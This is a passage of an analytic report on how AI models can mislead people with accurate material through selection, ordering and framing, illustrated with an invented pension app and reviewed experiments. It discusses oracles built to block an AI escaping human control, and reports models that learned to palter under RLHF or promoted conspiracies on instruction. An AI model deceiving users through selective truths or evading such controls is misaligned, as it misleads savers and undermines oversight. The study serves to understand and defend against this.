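A sender with many anecdotes nearly always has one very close to any target near the centre, so the shortfall there is almost zero. The shortfall reaches D only when the target is far from the centre, where anecdotes are sparse. Even a small difference in preferences can therefore lead the sender to choose an extreme anecdote, although the sender almost certainly has one from which the receiver could have learned nearly the exact truth.

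A receiver who knows how the sender chooses can correct for the bias but loses precision. If the sender always picks the highest of 20 bell-curve results like those in the fund example, the receiver can subtract 1.87. The corrected estimate has a standard error of about 0.53, compared with 0.22 for the average of all 20. Haghtalab and colleagues show that when extreme anecdotes are more common than in a bell curve, a receiver might learn more from a poorly informed friend with the same preferences than from an expert with different ones, because the expert has more extreme anecdotes to choose from.

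Savers who don't know the app's bias can't subtract it, and end up with both the bias and the loss of precision.

### Choosing the test instead of the result

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) considers a sender who must report every result honestly but decides which investigation to run. In the paper's example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict, initially believes that the probability of guilt is 0.3, and convicts if it reaches 0.5. With no investigation, the judge always acquits. A perfect investigation would lead to conviction in 30% of cases.

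The prosecutor can do better with a less accurate investigation. It always gives the result "guilty" for a guilty defendant, but also does so for three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, this gives:

| | Result "guilty" | Result "innocent" |
|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |

When the result is "guilty", the judge applies Bayes's rule:

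P(guilty | result "guilty") = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.5.

This just reaches the threshold, so the judge convicts 60 of the 100, even though the judge knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to maximise convictions, and even though the prosecutor reports every result. The investigation produces twice as many convictions as a perfect one would. The judge reaches the right verdict in 70 cases, the same number as with no investigation, when the judge would acquit everyone.

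The prosecutor gains because the judge switches abruptly from acquitting to convicting at a belief of 0.5. The prosecutor loses nothing from results of "innocent", since the judge would have acquitted those defendants anyway, and results of "guilty" raise the judge's belief just enough to convict. In the anecdote model, by contrast, the receiver's action changes gradually with belief. If the sender in that model can commit in advance to a rule for choosing anecdotes, the best rule is to send the most representative one. Many of a saver's decisions, such as whether to keep a fund, switch at a threshold as the judge's does.

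### Choosing a query

Kamenica and Gentzkow describe choosing an investigation as deciding whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run and what to ask an expert witness. Choosing a database query is much the same, because the model picks the question and the database returns a true answer.

Suppose a saver thinks a fund has a 30% chance of beating its benchmark in the long run, and would keep it if that chance were at least 50%. The model could run the query "Did the fund gain money last year?" In a rising market, the answer might be yes for every good fund and three in seven poor ones. Among 100 savers with such funds, 60 would get a yes and keep their funds, and half of those funds would be poor. A query comparing the fund with its benchmark would probably separate good funds from poor ones more reliably.

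The comparison fails if the model can see results before it decides what to display. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender can't conceal a result once it is known. They consider this realistic where the law requires disclosure, as with US prosecutors who hold material evidence that favours the accused, or where researchers must register a clinical trial before enrolling anyone. An AI model need not commit in advance. It may already have the whole record in its input, or it may run five queries and display one.

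With a trusting reader, this makes a large difference. Suppose the model has five queries as weak as the one above, and that their results are independent for poor funds. The chance that a poor fund gets at least one favourable answer is

1 − (4/7)⁵ ≈ 94%.

If the model shows only a favourable answer whenever there is one, and each saver believes the model made only one query, about 96 of the 100 savers keep their funds, compared with 60 when the model can't choose among results.

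This freedom can hurt the sender when the reader is suspicious. *Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) gives an example in which the reader can't see how the sender researches a claim. The reader initially thinks the claim has a 25% chance of being true. The sender gains nothing if the reader's final belief is below 40%, 1 if it is between 40% and 80%, and 3 if it is 80% or more. If the reader could observe the choice of research, the sender would pick a test that left the reader either certain that the claim was false or exactly 80% confident that it was true. The sender's expected gain would then be 3 × 0.25/0.8, or about 0.94.

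When the research is secret, the reader sees only whether the sender can produce proof that the claim is at least 50% likely. The sender could secretly run a weaker test that yields this proof more often. The reader expects this, so takes the proof to mean that the claim is exactly 50% likely, which reduces the sender's expected gain to 0.5. If the sender could also prove that a claim is at least 90% likely, the expected gain would rise to 0.83. Escudé concludes that a sender who can prove more is in much the same position as one with more power to commit.

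A system can also be only partly committed to its display rules. In an example from *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, a central bank usually issues its official report but sometimes releases a message chosen by the country's leader, and the firm reading it can't tell which has happened. A pension app might similarly follow the company's rules except when a prompt injection succeeds. A sensible reader would then have to discount every favourable screen a little, even those the rules produced.

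Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the sender can't gain more in any other communication game with the same information and preferences. The limit in the prosecutor's case is therefore 60%, however the two sides communicate. But the proof assumes that the reader understands how the sender chose what to show. The number of savers who kept their funds, 96, exceeds the limit because the savers didn't know about the other four queries.

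### Counting the model's freedom

One way to compare these designs is to count the different screens a model could produce. If there are n possible screens, the model's choice among them carries at most log₂ n bits.

A model that opens one of 50 views has log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits. If it can instead arrange any five of 200 items in order, there are

200 × 199 × 198 × 197 × 196 ≈ 304 billion

possible screens, which is about 38 bits. Nearly seven of these bits come from the order alone, more than the whole choice among 50 views. A model that writes 20 words using a vocabulary of 10,000 has 20 × log₂ 10,000, or about 266 bits, although most of those strings would be gibberish.

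When a company tests its design, its staff can check whether each of the 50 views would mislead a saver, but they can't check 304 billion screens.

The count also depends on the size of the items. Suppose a company's documents contain 10,000 words, 1,500 of them distinct, and the model fills a 100-word screen. The table shows how much freedom the model has as the items get smaller, assuming that it can repeat single words but not longer items.

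| Smallest item the model may select | Items available | Items on the screen | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A page of 100 words | 100 | 1 | 6.6 |
| A sentence of 20 words | 500 | 5 | 45 |
| A fragment of 5 words | 2,000 | 20 | 219 |
| A single word | 1,500 | 100 | 1,055 |
| Free text from a 10,000-word vocabulary | 10,000 | 100 | 1,329 |

A model that selects single words from the company's documents is practically writing, since it has nearly 80% as many bits of choice as a model that writes freely. Suppose a factsheet contains the sentences "The fund's 1-year return was 9%. The benchmark's 1-year return was 14%." A model that may select fragments can join "The fund's 1-year return was" to "14%", making a false sentence out of exact quotations.

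The limit on false statements therefore depends on each item's meaning as well as its length. An item should contain a complete fact, including the subject, time period and value, so that placing it beside another item can't change its meaning. Even a short table row can do this.

### Low-bandwidth oracles

AI safety researchers proposed a similar restriction for a more extreme problem. They use the term *oracle* for an AI system that can act only by answering questions. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) considers a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, its goal is to escape human control, and at least one possible answer would lead its users to release it.

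A *low-bandwidth oracle* can choose only from a list of permitted answers. In the most restricted case, it answers a single question with yes or no, and neither answer is likely to lead to the oracle's release. For longer answers, the designers could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only answers shorter than that. To ask which company's shares will do best next week, they would give the oracle a list of companies and later reward it according to how well the shares of the company it chose performed.

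An action selector works almost the same way, but its designers usually have a milder danger in mind. Armstrong and O'Rourke also require the oracle's reward to be *episodic*, which an ordinary list of operations doesn't guarantee. An oracle with an episodic reward optimizes only its reward for the next answer. Otherwise, it might give a series of answers that are each safe but dangerous in combination.

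They give the example of a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits to answer, when designers are confident only that messages of up to 5 bits are safe. The designers could ask two oracles for 5 bits each. This works if the designers can check and reward the first half before they ask for the second. If they can judge only the complete answer, the two oracles could each supply half of a dangerous message, because two messages that are safe separately may be dangerous together.

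Pairs of screens can mislead in the same way. The pension app might show the fund's one-year return of 9%, then a savings account paying 4%. Both screens are accurate, and the company's staff may have approved each one, but together they suggest that 9% was a good result. If a saver opens seven screens, each chosen from 50, the model has over 39 bits of choice in total, slightly more than when it arranges five items out of 200. A model trained to keep customers invested over many months would also violate the condition that its reward be episodic.

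### Why few bits can have a large effect

A bit count measures how many different things a model could show, not how much each would affect the reader. The prosecutor needed only two possible results, so each report carried at most one bit. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender with full commitment never needs more possible messages than the receiver has possible actions. So for a yes-or-no decision, one bit can persuade a rational reader as effectively as any longer report.

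The report gives the judge only about 0.28 bits of information about guilt, but it raises the conviction rate from zero to 60%. Before the report, the judge's uncertainty, measured as entropy, is 0.88 bits. Afterwards it is 1 bit in the 60% of cases where the result is "guilty" and zero in the rest, an average of 0.6 bits.

A short answer can also change the fact it describes. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) warns that an oracle rewarded for being right, and free to word its own answer, may choose wording that makes the answer come true. An oracle limited to a fixed list can't choose its wording, but picking one share from the list can still prompt investors to buy it and push up its price.

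Armstrong and O'Rourke built a small simulation of 26 fictional companies in which publishing a prediction changed the outcome. When people could read a prediction, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted amount. If a company would have made 6 without a prediction, publishing a prediction of 6 raised its profit to 7.8. A published prediction of 10.5 would have come exactly true, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The researchers avoided rewarding such predictions by training the system only on occasions when nobody saw its answer. A commercial assistant lacks this safeguard if it learns from what customers do after reading its screens.

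## What have experiments found about misleading people with true material?

Experiments can measure how far a choice among true items misleads people. In most experiments, however, the persuader wrote whole sentences as well as choosing facts, so the results apply more directly to ordinary chatbots than to a model that only opens prepared screens.

### One true sentence from a passage

*Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models* (Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2019) reports the closest test of selection alone. The researchers used two sets of reading exams for Chinese students learning English, where each question has a passage and several possible answers. Their software took one answer, right or wrong, and picked the sentence in the passage that best supported it, without writing anything itself.

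To choose the sentence, it relied on a second model, the judge, which had learned to answer exam questions. For a question Q with options A, the software looked for the sentence s that gave the judge the highest probability of choosing the assigned answer i:

p(i | s, Q, A).

One version tried every sentence on the judge. Another learned to predict the judge's response, and on one of the exams its choices convinced people slightly more often than the first version's. Perez and colleagues suggest that the first version sometimes chose sentences that exploited a quirk of the judge and meant little to a human.

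People recruited online then answered 100 questions from each exam. They saw the question, the options and one sentence, but not the passage. The table shows how often they chose the answer the sentence was meant to support. RACE has formal passages and four options per question, while DREAM has dialogues and three options.

| Exam and supported answer | No sentence | Sentence chosen by software | Sentence chosen by people |
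|---|---|---|---|
| RACE, right answer | 52.5% | 74.6% | 75.1% |
| RACE, wrong answer | 15.8% | 31.1% | 30.4% |
| DREAM, right answer | 43.3% | 77.3% | 84.9% |
| DREAM, wrong answer | 28.4% | 36.3% | 33.5% |

On RACE, one genuine sentence nearly doubled the share of people who chose a particular wrong answer.

Right answers were easier to support with every method the software used. But much of the gap between 74.6% and 31.1% existed before people saw a sentence, because they could often guess the right answer from the question. Comparing the change in odds accounts for this. On RACE, the sentence multiplied the odds of choosing the supported answer by 2.7 when that answer was right and by 2.4 when it was wrong, a small difference. On DREAM, the factors were 4.5 and 1.4, so the sentence helped right answers much more. The DREAM dialogues are shorter, with about 12 sentences compared with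 18 in RACE passages, which may have left the software fewer misleading sentences to choose from.

In one DREAM dialogue, two people talk about life in 50 years' time, and the exam question is what they are discussing. The options are computers in the future, people's imagination, and possible changes in the future, which is the correct answer. For each option, the software found a line that, shown alone, made a judge model more than 99% confident in that option.

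People did much better when they saw the sentences for every option together. On RACE, they saw about three sentences per question. With the best selection method, they answered 73.2% of questions correctly, compared with 82.3% for people who read the full passage.

The software used BERT, a language model from 2018, and a current model would probably choose more persuasive sentences. Participants had no other source, whereas a saver using an app can open a second screen. But each exam question had one correct answer, and a question such as whether a fund is "doing well" leaves much more room for a misleading choice.

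### What readers infer from silence

A participant who sees one sentence could in principle wonder why nobody showed the others. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this kind of scepticism in a laboratory version of Grossman's seller and buyers. One player had private information and could disclose it or stay silent, and the other had to act on whatever the first player disclosed. The first player could not add persuasive prose, so the experiment measured the effect of selection alone.

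The informed players disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many of the other players were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't seen, so silence did not reveal bad news to them, although the theory of unravelling predicts that it would. The informed players seemed to anticipate this. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected the other player to act, and on average their expectations were correct.

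Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism when players did not receive repeated feedback. Savers get very little such feedback. Someone who keeps a fund after seeing a favourable panel may wait years to learn that it was a poor choice, and may never learn which figures the panel left out. Unlike the laboratory players, savers may also not know that the missing information exists.

### A true answer to a direct question

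A sceptical reader can ask for the missing fact, but the answer can be true and still mislead. In *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017), 80 students each played the owner of a piece of land worth $36–44 million for ordinary housing and more than $60 million for commercial development. Each student negotiated face to face with a buyer who was secretly working for the researchers. The student knew that the buyer's firm built housing, but not that it now planned a commercial development.

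The researchers prompted the students to ask about commercial plans. Some buyers told the truth and some lied. Others paltered, beginning with the true statement "We have only ever developed residential property before." The students then wrote down the lowest price they would accept.

| Buyer's answer | Students who believed the plan was commercial | Average lowest price |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million |
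| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million |

The palter and the lie did not differ significantly on either measure. The palter lowered the price students would accept by about $7 million compared with the truth.

The experiment measured more than selection, because the buyers could talk and their manner may have helped to convince the students. But the sentence that misled the students stated a simple fact about past projects, which a company's database could hold and a prepared screen could display. The pension app would do something similar if a saver asked whether the fund had beaten its benchmark and the model opened the one-year return panel.

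Before the students learned the truth, they trusted the palterer about as much as the honest buyer. Afterwards, their trust in the palterer fell by 1.85 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.24 points for buyers who had lied. Customers misled by accurate panels in a company's app therefore probably wouldn't be much more forgiving than if the app had lied. In a separate experiment, Rogers and colleagues found that people judge a palter more harshly when it answers a direct question than when someone volunteers it.

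People seem more willing to palter, or mislead with true statements, than to lie. Rogers and colleagues asked 550 people to imagine selling a used car that had twice failed to start. One group could tell the truth or claim that the car had never had problems. The other could tell the truth or say that the car had recently started without trouble in freezing weather. The lie gave an 80% chance of a sale and a one-dollar bonus, while the palter gave only a 60% chance. Even so, 71% of the second group chose the palter, while 55% of the first group chose the lie. Those who paltered also found their choice easier to defend, since participants rated the palter as much more ethical than the lie.

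Questions about the data in other papers by Francesca Gino, one of the five authors, later led her collaborators to document who had collected the data for their joint work. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, three of her four co-authors on this paper say that Gino did not collect data for any of the experiments described here, and the fourth answers "Don't know".

### True stories about vaccines

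In a laboratory, everyone sees the misleading item. Outside it, the total harm also depends on how many people see it:

total effect = average effect per view × number of views.

Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, estimated both factors for 13,206 vaccine-related links by combining laboratory experiments on 18,725 people with crowdsourcing and machine learning. They compared posts that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation with unflagged content that encouraged doubts about vaccines, such as an accurate article about a young, healthy person who died after receiving a COVID-19 vaccine. Such deaths were rare, but a reader could easily conclude that the vaccine was dangerous.

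The unflagged content was less persuasive than the flagged misinformation, according to MIT Sloan (2024), but far more people saw it. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* reports that the unflagged content's total effect was 46 times that of the flagged misinformation. Since each view had a smaller effect on average, the unflagged content must have had more than 46 times as many views. The researchers' exploratory analysis suggests that up to 3 million more Americans could have got vaccinated if Facebook users had not seen the vaccine-sceptical content.

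Journalists and other users wrote these headlines and articles freely, so the study does not isolate the effect of selection. Also, "unflagged" does not mean that anyone had verified every statement. The study is useful here mainly because it separates the effect of each view from the number of views. Its per-view result suggests that an accurate but misleading screen would do less harm each time than a falsehood. But if a popular app shows the same screen to millions of customers, the total harm could be larger, and a fact-checker looking for false statements would find none.

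### Chatbots limited to accurate claims

Language models can choose a different set of facts for each reader. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive a model remains when it has to be accurate. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a chatbot that the researchers had told to argue for or against the theory. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the discussion. A separate AI system with internet access checked the chatbot's claims.

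The first three experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model. In the third, the researchers told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

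The instruction cut the chatbot's ability to promote conspiracy theories by roughly two-thirds and left its ability to debunk them almost unchanged.

Part of that reduction came from conversations in which the model did not really try to promote the theory. This happened in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to do so, and the model often ended up arguing against the theory once it began to set out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points across that 15%. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% of the standard version's. The accuracy requirement thus protected people less than the overall average suggests.

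The remaining effect does not appear to depend on the few false claims that the model still made. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 5.1 points, though Costello and colleagues chose this comparison after seeing the data. They call the technique paltering and distinguish *local* truth, the accuracy of each claim, from *global* truth, the accuracy of the conclusion that the claims support.

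In the fourth experiment, the researchers tested newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 usually refused to promote the theories or argued against them, and belief fell by 14.0 points. The other three did as they were told:

| Model | Increase in belief | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 88.6% |

Claude made fewer false claims than the other models and raised belief the most. This is further evidence that persuasion does not depend on a high rate of falsehoods, but it does not show that accuracy made Claude more persuasive, because the models differ in many other ways.

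All these chatbots wrote free prose. Trusted software that supplies the facts enforces the truth of each statement more strictly than an instruction can, but it does not make the model switch to the side the facts support. A model that only picks screens never has to write out an argument, so it may also have fewer chances to detect that the facts favor the other side.

Corrections worked well in these experiments. After the chatbot with its safeguards removed had promoted a theory, a second conversation rebutted its false claims, and belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. A palter contains no false claim to rebut, so somebody has to notice that context is missing before a correction can supply it.

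### The number of facts

The chatbots in the first three experiments made about 12 checkable claims per conversation that were relevant to the participant's theory. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) examines whether the number of claims affects persuasion. The researchers randomly assigned prompts telling models how to persuade, counted the claims each prompt produced, and compared the counts with participants' attitudes afterwards. Prompts that produced more claims tended to persuade more. The random assignment makes this better evidence than a simple correlation, but a prompt that produces more claims may also change the tone or structure of the argument.

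*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports a more direct test. When the researchers limited how much the AI could say in a conversation, its persuasiveness fell to the level of the human experts. Human persuaders who made more checkable claims also tended to do better, so the advantage of having more facts is not limited to AI. The facts may not account for the whole effect, because the models in both studies wrote free prose and a limit on output also restricts explanation and rapport.

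These findings suggest that a model is less persuasive if it can show only one or two facts at a time. The pension app's one-year panel contains much less information than a dozen tailored claims. But the exam experiments show that a single sentence can mislead people who have no other information.

### Training for satisfied users

Costello and colleagues told their models to mislead. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models learn to mislead without being told to when they are trained with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly.

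Liang and colleagues compared small Llama models before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. They used a simulated shop in which the customer sees only a product's price and asks the assistant about a feature. The assistant may know that the product has the feature, know that it doesn't, or have no information. When the product lacked the feature, the assistant claimed that it had it 11.8% of the time before this training and 67.9% of the time afterwards. The model's own probability estimates suggest that it still tracked the facts nearly as well after training but reported them less faithfully.

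Misleading truths, or palters, also became more common after the training. One of the paper's examples could have come from the pension app: "Historically, the fund has demonstrated strong returns", with no mention of the high risks. Paltering rose by 57.8% in the shop, but by only 7.9% on a broader set of 2,400 scenarios and 4.1% on political questions.

Paltering also became more harmful. Liang and colleagues estimated how much each kind of misleading language worsened customers' choices, holding the other kinds constant. The loss associated with paltering grew from 0.49 to 0.89 on their scale, making it the most damaging of the four kinds they measured. The loss from unsupported claims hardly changed, going from 0.58 to 0.53.

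These results are only suggestive. The trained models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters and are now old, and another language model decided which answers counted as paltering. Human raters often disagreed about this, with agreement scores between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. However, the AI judge matched the majority whenever at least 80% of the raters gave the same answer.

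The assistants wrote free prose, so they could lie as well as mislead with true statements. In a system where trusted software supplies the facts, the model can't claim that a product has a feature it lacks. But if the developer still rewards the model for pleasing customers, it may learn to please them by choosing screens that make the product look good. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

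Liang and colleagues also gave larger commercial models of the time a conflict of interest. They asked the models to serve both the user and an institution, as a company's own assistant usually has to. All four kinds of misleading language became more common. In GPT-4o-mini, for example, paltering rose by 9.7%.

### Assistants with something to sell

A company may also tell its assistant to favour certain products. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers randomly chose one in five of the books each person saw to be "sponsored", so sponsorship was unrelated to quality. Some people used a search page, and others talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The model showed its recommendations in a row that people could swipe through.

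Afterwards, the researchers asked people whether they had noticed any steering and which books the system had favoured. The last column shows the share of the books each person named that were sponsored, averaged across people. Those who noticed no steering count as zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming them |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
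| Chatbot showed them first, with their original descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The second row is closest to a model that chooses what to show but doesn't write the facts. Choosing at random would have produced a rate of about 20%, so placement had a small effect, which did not differ significantly from that of the search page. Letting the model write persuasive descriptions added 34 points, so taking away its prose removed most of its influence on this task.

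That comparison probably understates how strong an effect selection can have, because the chatbot controlled only the order of the books. Each catalogue search returned five books, exactly one of them sponsored. A model free to choose all five could have shown only sponsored books, and readers would have had little chance of noticing.

The persuasive chatbots could usually persuade people without demonstrable falsehoods, which were only 3 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than in those of other books. Praise that the catalogue could not confirm was 43 points more common, so much of the material was not strictly accurate either. The techniques that best predicted a sponsored choice made the other books less attractive, either by adding caveats and warnings or by describing them too flatly to interest a reader. Descriptions of sponsored books were also 67 words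 longer on average. The researchers did not assign these techniques at random, so they can't be sure which ones changed people's minds.

Telling people about the sponsorship through a warning and labels lowered the rate from 61.2% to 55.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant. People could also swap their chosen book for a dollar, and those a chatbot had steered kept theirs about as often as everyone else. When the researchers then revealed the steering, the share who kept their books fell by only about 5 percentage points. People may be more careful with larger financial decisions, such as pensions, than with these cheap e-books.

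A model that only opens prepared views can still use some of these techniques. To favour one fund, it could open that fund's full performance page but only a one-line summary of each rival. It could also show the rivals' fees and risk warnings but not those of the favoured fund, and every word on the screen would still be accurate.

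## How do order, layout and trust marks change what people conclude?

Presentation can influence readers even when nothing is left out. The two layouts below show the same five figures from the invented pension fund's record, with the same labels.

```
LAYOUT A

Growth Fund
1-year return                +9%
5-year return                +2%

More about this fund
Annual fee                  1.4%
3-year return                -4%
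Benchmark, 1-year return    +14%
```

```
LAYOUT B

Growth Fund
Benchmark, 1-year return    +14%
1-year return                +9%
3-year return                -4%

More about this fund
Annual fee                  1.4%
5-year return                +2%
```

Layout A suggests a fund that is growing, while Layout B suggests one that trails its benchmark and has lost money. Software that compares each figure with the database would pass both. The model can favour either conclusion if it can order the rows or choose between two prepared views, but not if the company's designers set the layout.

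### The same search results in a different order

The best-known experiments on order are five that Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published in 2015, and that Epstein (2023) included in testimony to the US Senate's judiciary committee. In the first three, 306 people in San Diego spent up to 15 minutes researching the two candidates in Australia's 2010 election, about whom they knew almost nothing. Everyone used a mock search engine with the same 30 results over five pages. Some people saw results favouring Julia Gillard first and those favouring Tony Abbott last, while others saw the reverse order or a balanced one.

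Epstein and Robertson asked people how they would vote before and after the search. They reported the result as "vote manipulation power":

(x′ − x) / x,

where x is the number of people who chose the candidate favoured by their ranking before the search, and x′ is the number who did so afterwards. When they repeated the experiment online with 2,100 Americans, x was 701 and x′ was 961, an increase of 37.1%.

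Among the 1,400 people in the two groups with biased rankings, the share choosing the favoured candidate rose from 50% to 69%, or by about 19 percentage points. The 37% figure is easy to misread as the share of voters who changed their minds. The table gives both figures for the experiments where the published counts allow it. The last two columns cover only people who saw a biased ranking.

| Experiment | People | Published figure | Chose the favoured side before | Afterwards |
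|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, Australian election (three experiments) | 306 | 36.7% to 63.3% | 45% | 67% |
| US online, Australian election | 2,100 | 37.1% | 50% | 69% |
| India, during the 2014 election | 2,150 | 10.6% | 34% | 37% |
| US online, whether AI is useful or dangerous | 378 | 25.0% | 50% | 63% |

In *Watching the watchers*, Zweig criticises the published measure because it adds up the shifts towards every candidate, although a real manipulator would favour only one. Zweig calculates that the rankings in India moved between 2% and 4% of voters, depending on the candidate. Epstein and Robertson got their often-quoted figure of about 20% from the same experiment, after removing 56 people who had moved away from the favoured candidate.

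The Indian voters were in the middle of a real campaign and knew the candidates well, which probably explains much of the difference. A saver looking up an unfamiliar fund may be more like the Americans choosing between two Australian candidates.

In the US online experiment, 91.4% of those who saw a biased ranking showed no awareness of the bias. The 120 who noticed it were no less affected, since the published measure of the ranking's effect was 45.0% for them and 36.3% for the rest.

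Later experiments found similar effects. In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) used Britain's 2015 election and found an effect of 39.0%. In *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and Li (2024) recruited people without strong opinions on three other subjects and found increases of 25.0% for artificial intelligence, 30.9% for fracking and 17.8% for whether people are born gay. The data for the first two date from 2016. *The Video Manipulation Effect (VME)* applies the same measure to the order of YouTube videos and reports 51.5% in its first experiment.

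### When both sides fit on one page

In Epstein and Robertson's biased rankings, at least five of the six results on the first page favoured one candidate. People who read no further saw mostly one side, so the experiments can't separate the effect of order from the effect of what people read.

Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021), in *This Is Not What We Ordered*, tested whether the order of results affects how people's attitudes change. They gave 364 people with mild views on a topic, such as whether zoos should exist, a single page with five results for each side. The most extreme order put all the results for one side above all the results for the other. After reading, 70% had changed their attitude by at least one point on a seven-point scale, but the average size of the change did not differ significantly between the orders. In a second analysis, the data were about 8.6 times as likely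 if order had no effect as if it had one.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the main test measured how far attitudes moved, but not in which direction. It could therefore have missed an effect of order that moved people towards the top results. The sample size was also chosen to detect a moderate effect, not a small one.

Still, both sets of experiments make sense if order works mainly by determining what people read. Draws and colleagues found some support for this in an exploratory analysis, where people tended to adopt the majority view among the results they had examined. If so, moving the benchmark in the pension app from the first row to the third would matter less than moving it so far down that the saver has to scroll to see it.

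Position had a small effect in a more recent experiment with AI-written text. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search pages about disputed health issues. Compared with no summary, a summary that stressed benefits or harms shifted attitudes towards the side it stressed by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The shift was 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations larger when the summary was at the top of the page than when it was in the middle. Position did not significantly affect what people intended to do or which policies they supported.

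### Reordering social media feeds

Laboratory experiments last minutes, but *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a test on the social network X that lasted ten days. After a three-day baseline, the researchers changed the order of people's own feeds for a week. In the summer before the 2024 US election, 1,256 people completed the study. Participants used a browser extension that sent each post to a language model, which looked for eight attitudes such as hostility to the other party or support for political violence.

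In one experiment with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for half of them. Afterwards, that half rated people in the opposing party 2.11 degrees warmer than the control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). In a parallel experiment with 529 people, showing people more hostile posts made their ratings 2.48 degrees cooler. But that extension inserted posts from other participants' feeds, so only the first experiment tested reordering alone.

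*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* appeared in *Science* in November 2025. "We didn't remove anything," co-author Chenyan Jia told Northeastern University. People whose feeds ranked hostile posts lower saw 91% fewer of them than the control group, so putting an item last in a long list is almost the same as removing it.

Two degrees is a small change, though Piccardi and colleagues equate it with about three years of growing hostility between the US parties. They surveyed people the day after the experiment ended and don't know how long the effect lasted.

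Some effects of a feed can last after it is switched off. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved opinions on policy and current events to the right by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching it off for existing users had no comparable effect, probably because the algorithm had led them to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following afterwards. Neither switch changed hostility between the parties.

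The algorithm also adds posts from accounts that people don't follow, so this experiment measured more than the effect of order. But a pension app could have a similar lasting effect. If a favourable ordering leads a saver to add a fund to a watchlist, the app may keep showing that fund after the company has corrected the order.

### Framing, defaults and timing

Wording can change people's choices even when they read all of it. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked students to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72% chose the certain option. A second group read the same options described as deaths: 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-third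 chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the certain option.

The result has replicated well. Klein and colleagues' *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014) repeated the problem with over 6,000 people in 36 samples and found the effect again, at about half its original size.

A pension app can describe the same charge in several ways. On a holding of £12,000, it could show "Annual fee: 1.4%", "You pay £168 a year" or "98.6% of your money stays invested each year". If the company's writers have prepared all three templates, a model that chooses among them also chooses how the charge is framed.

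Defaults can have larger effects, because many people never change them. In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), Madrian and Shea studied a US company that began enrolling new employees in its retirement plan unless they opted out. Of these employees, 86% participated, compared with 49% of similar employees who had to sign up themselves. Many of the new employees also kept the default contribution and fund. That default determined what people did with their money, so it was much stronger than a chart that opens on the one-year period. But a saver who never changes the chart's period will see only the 9%.

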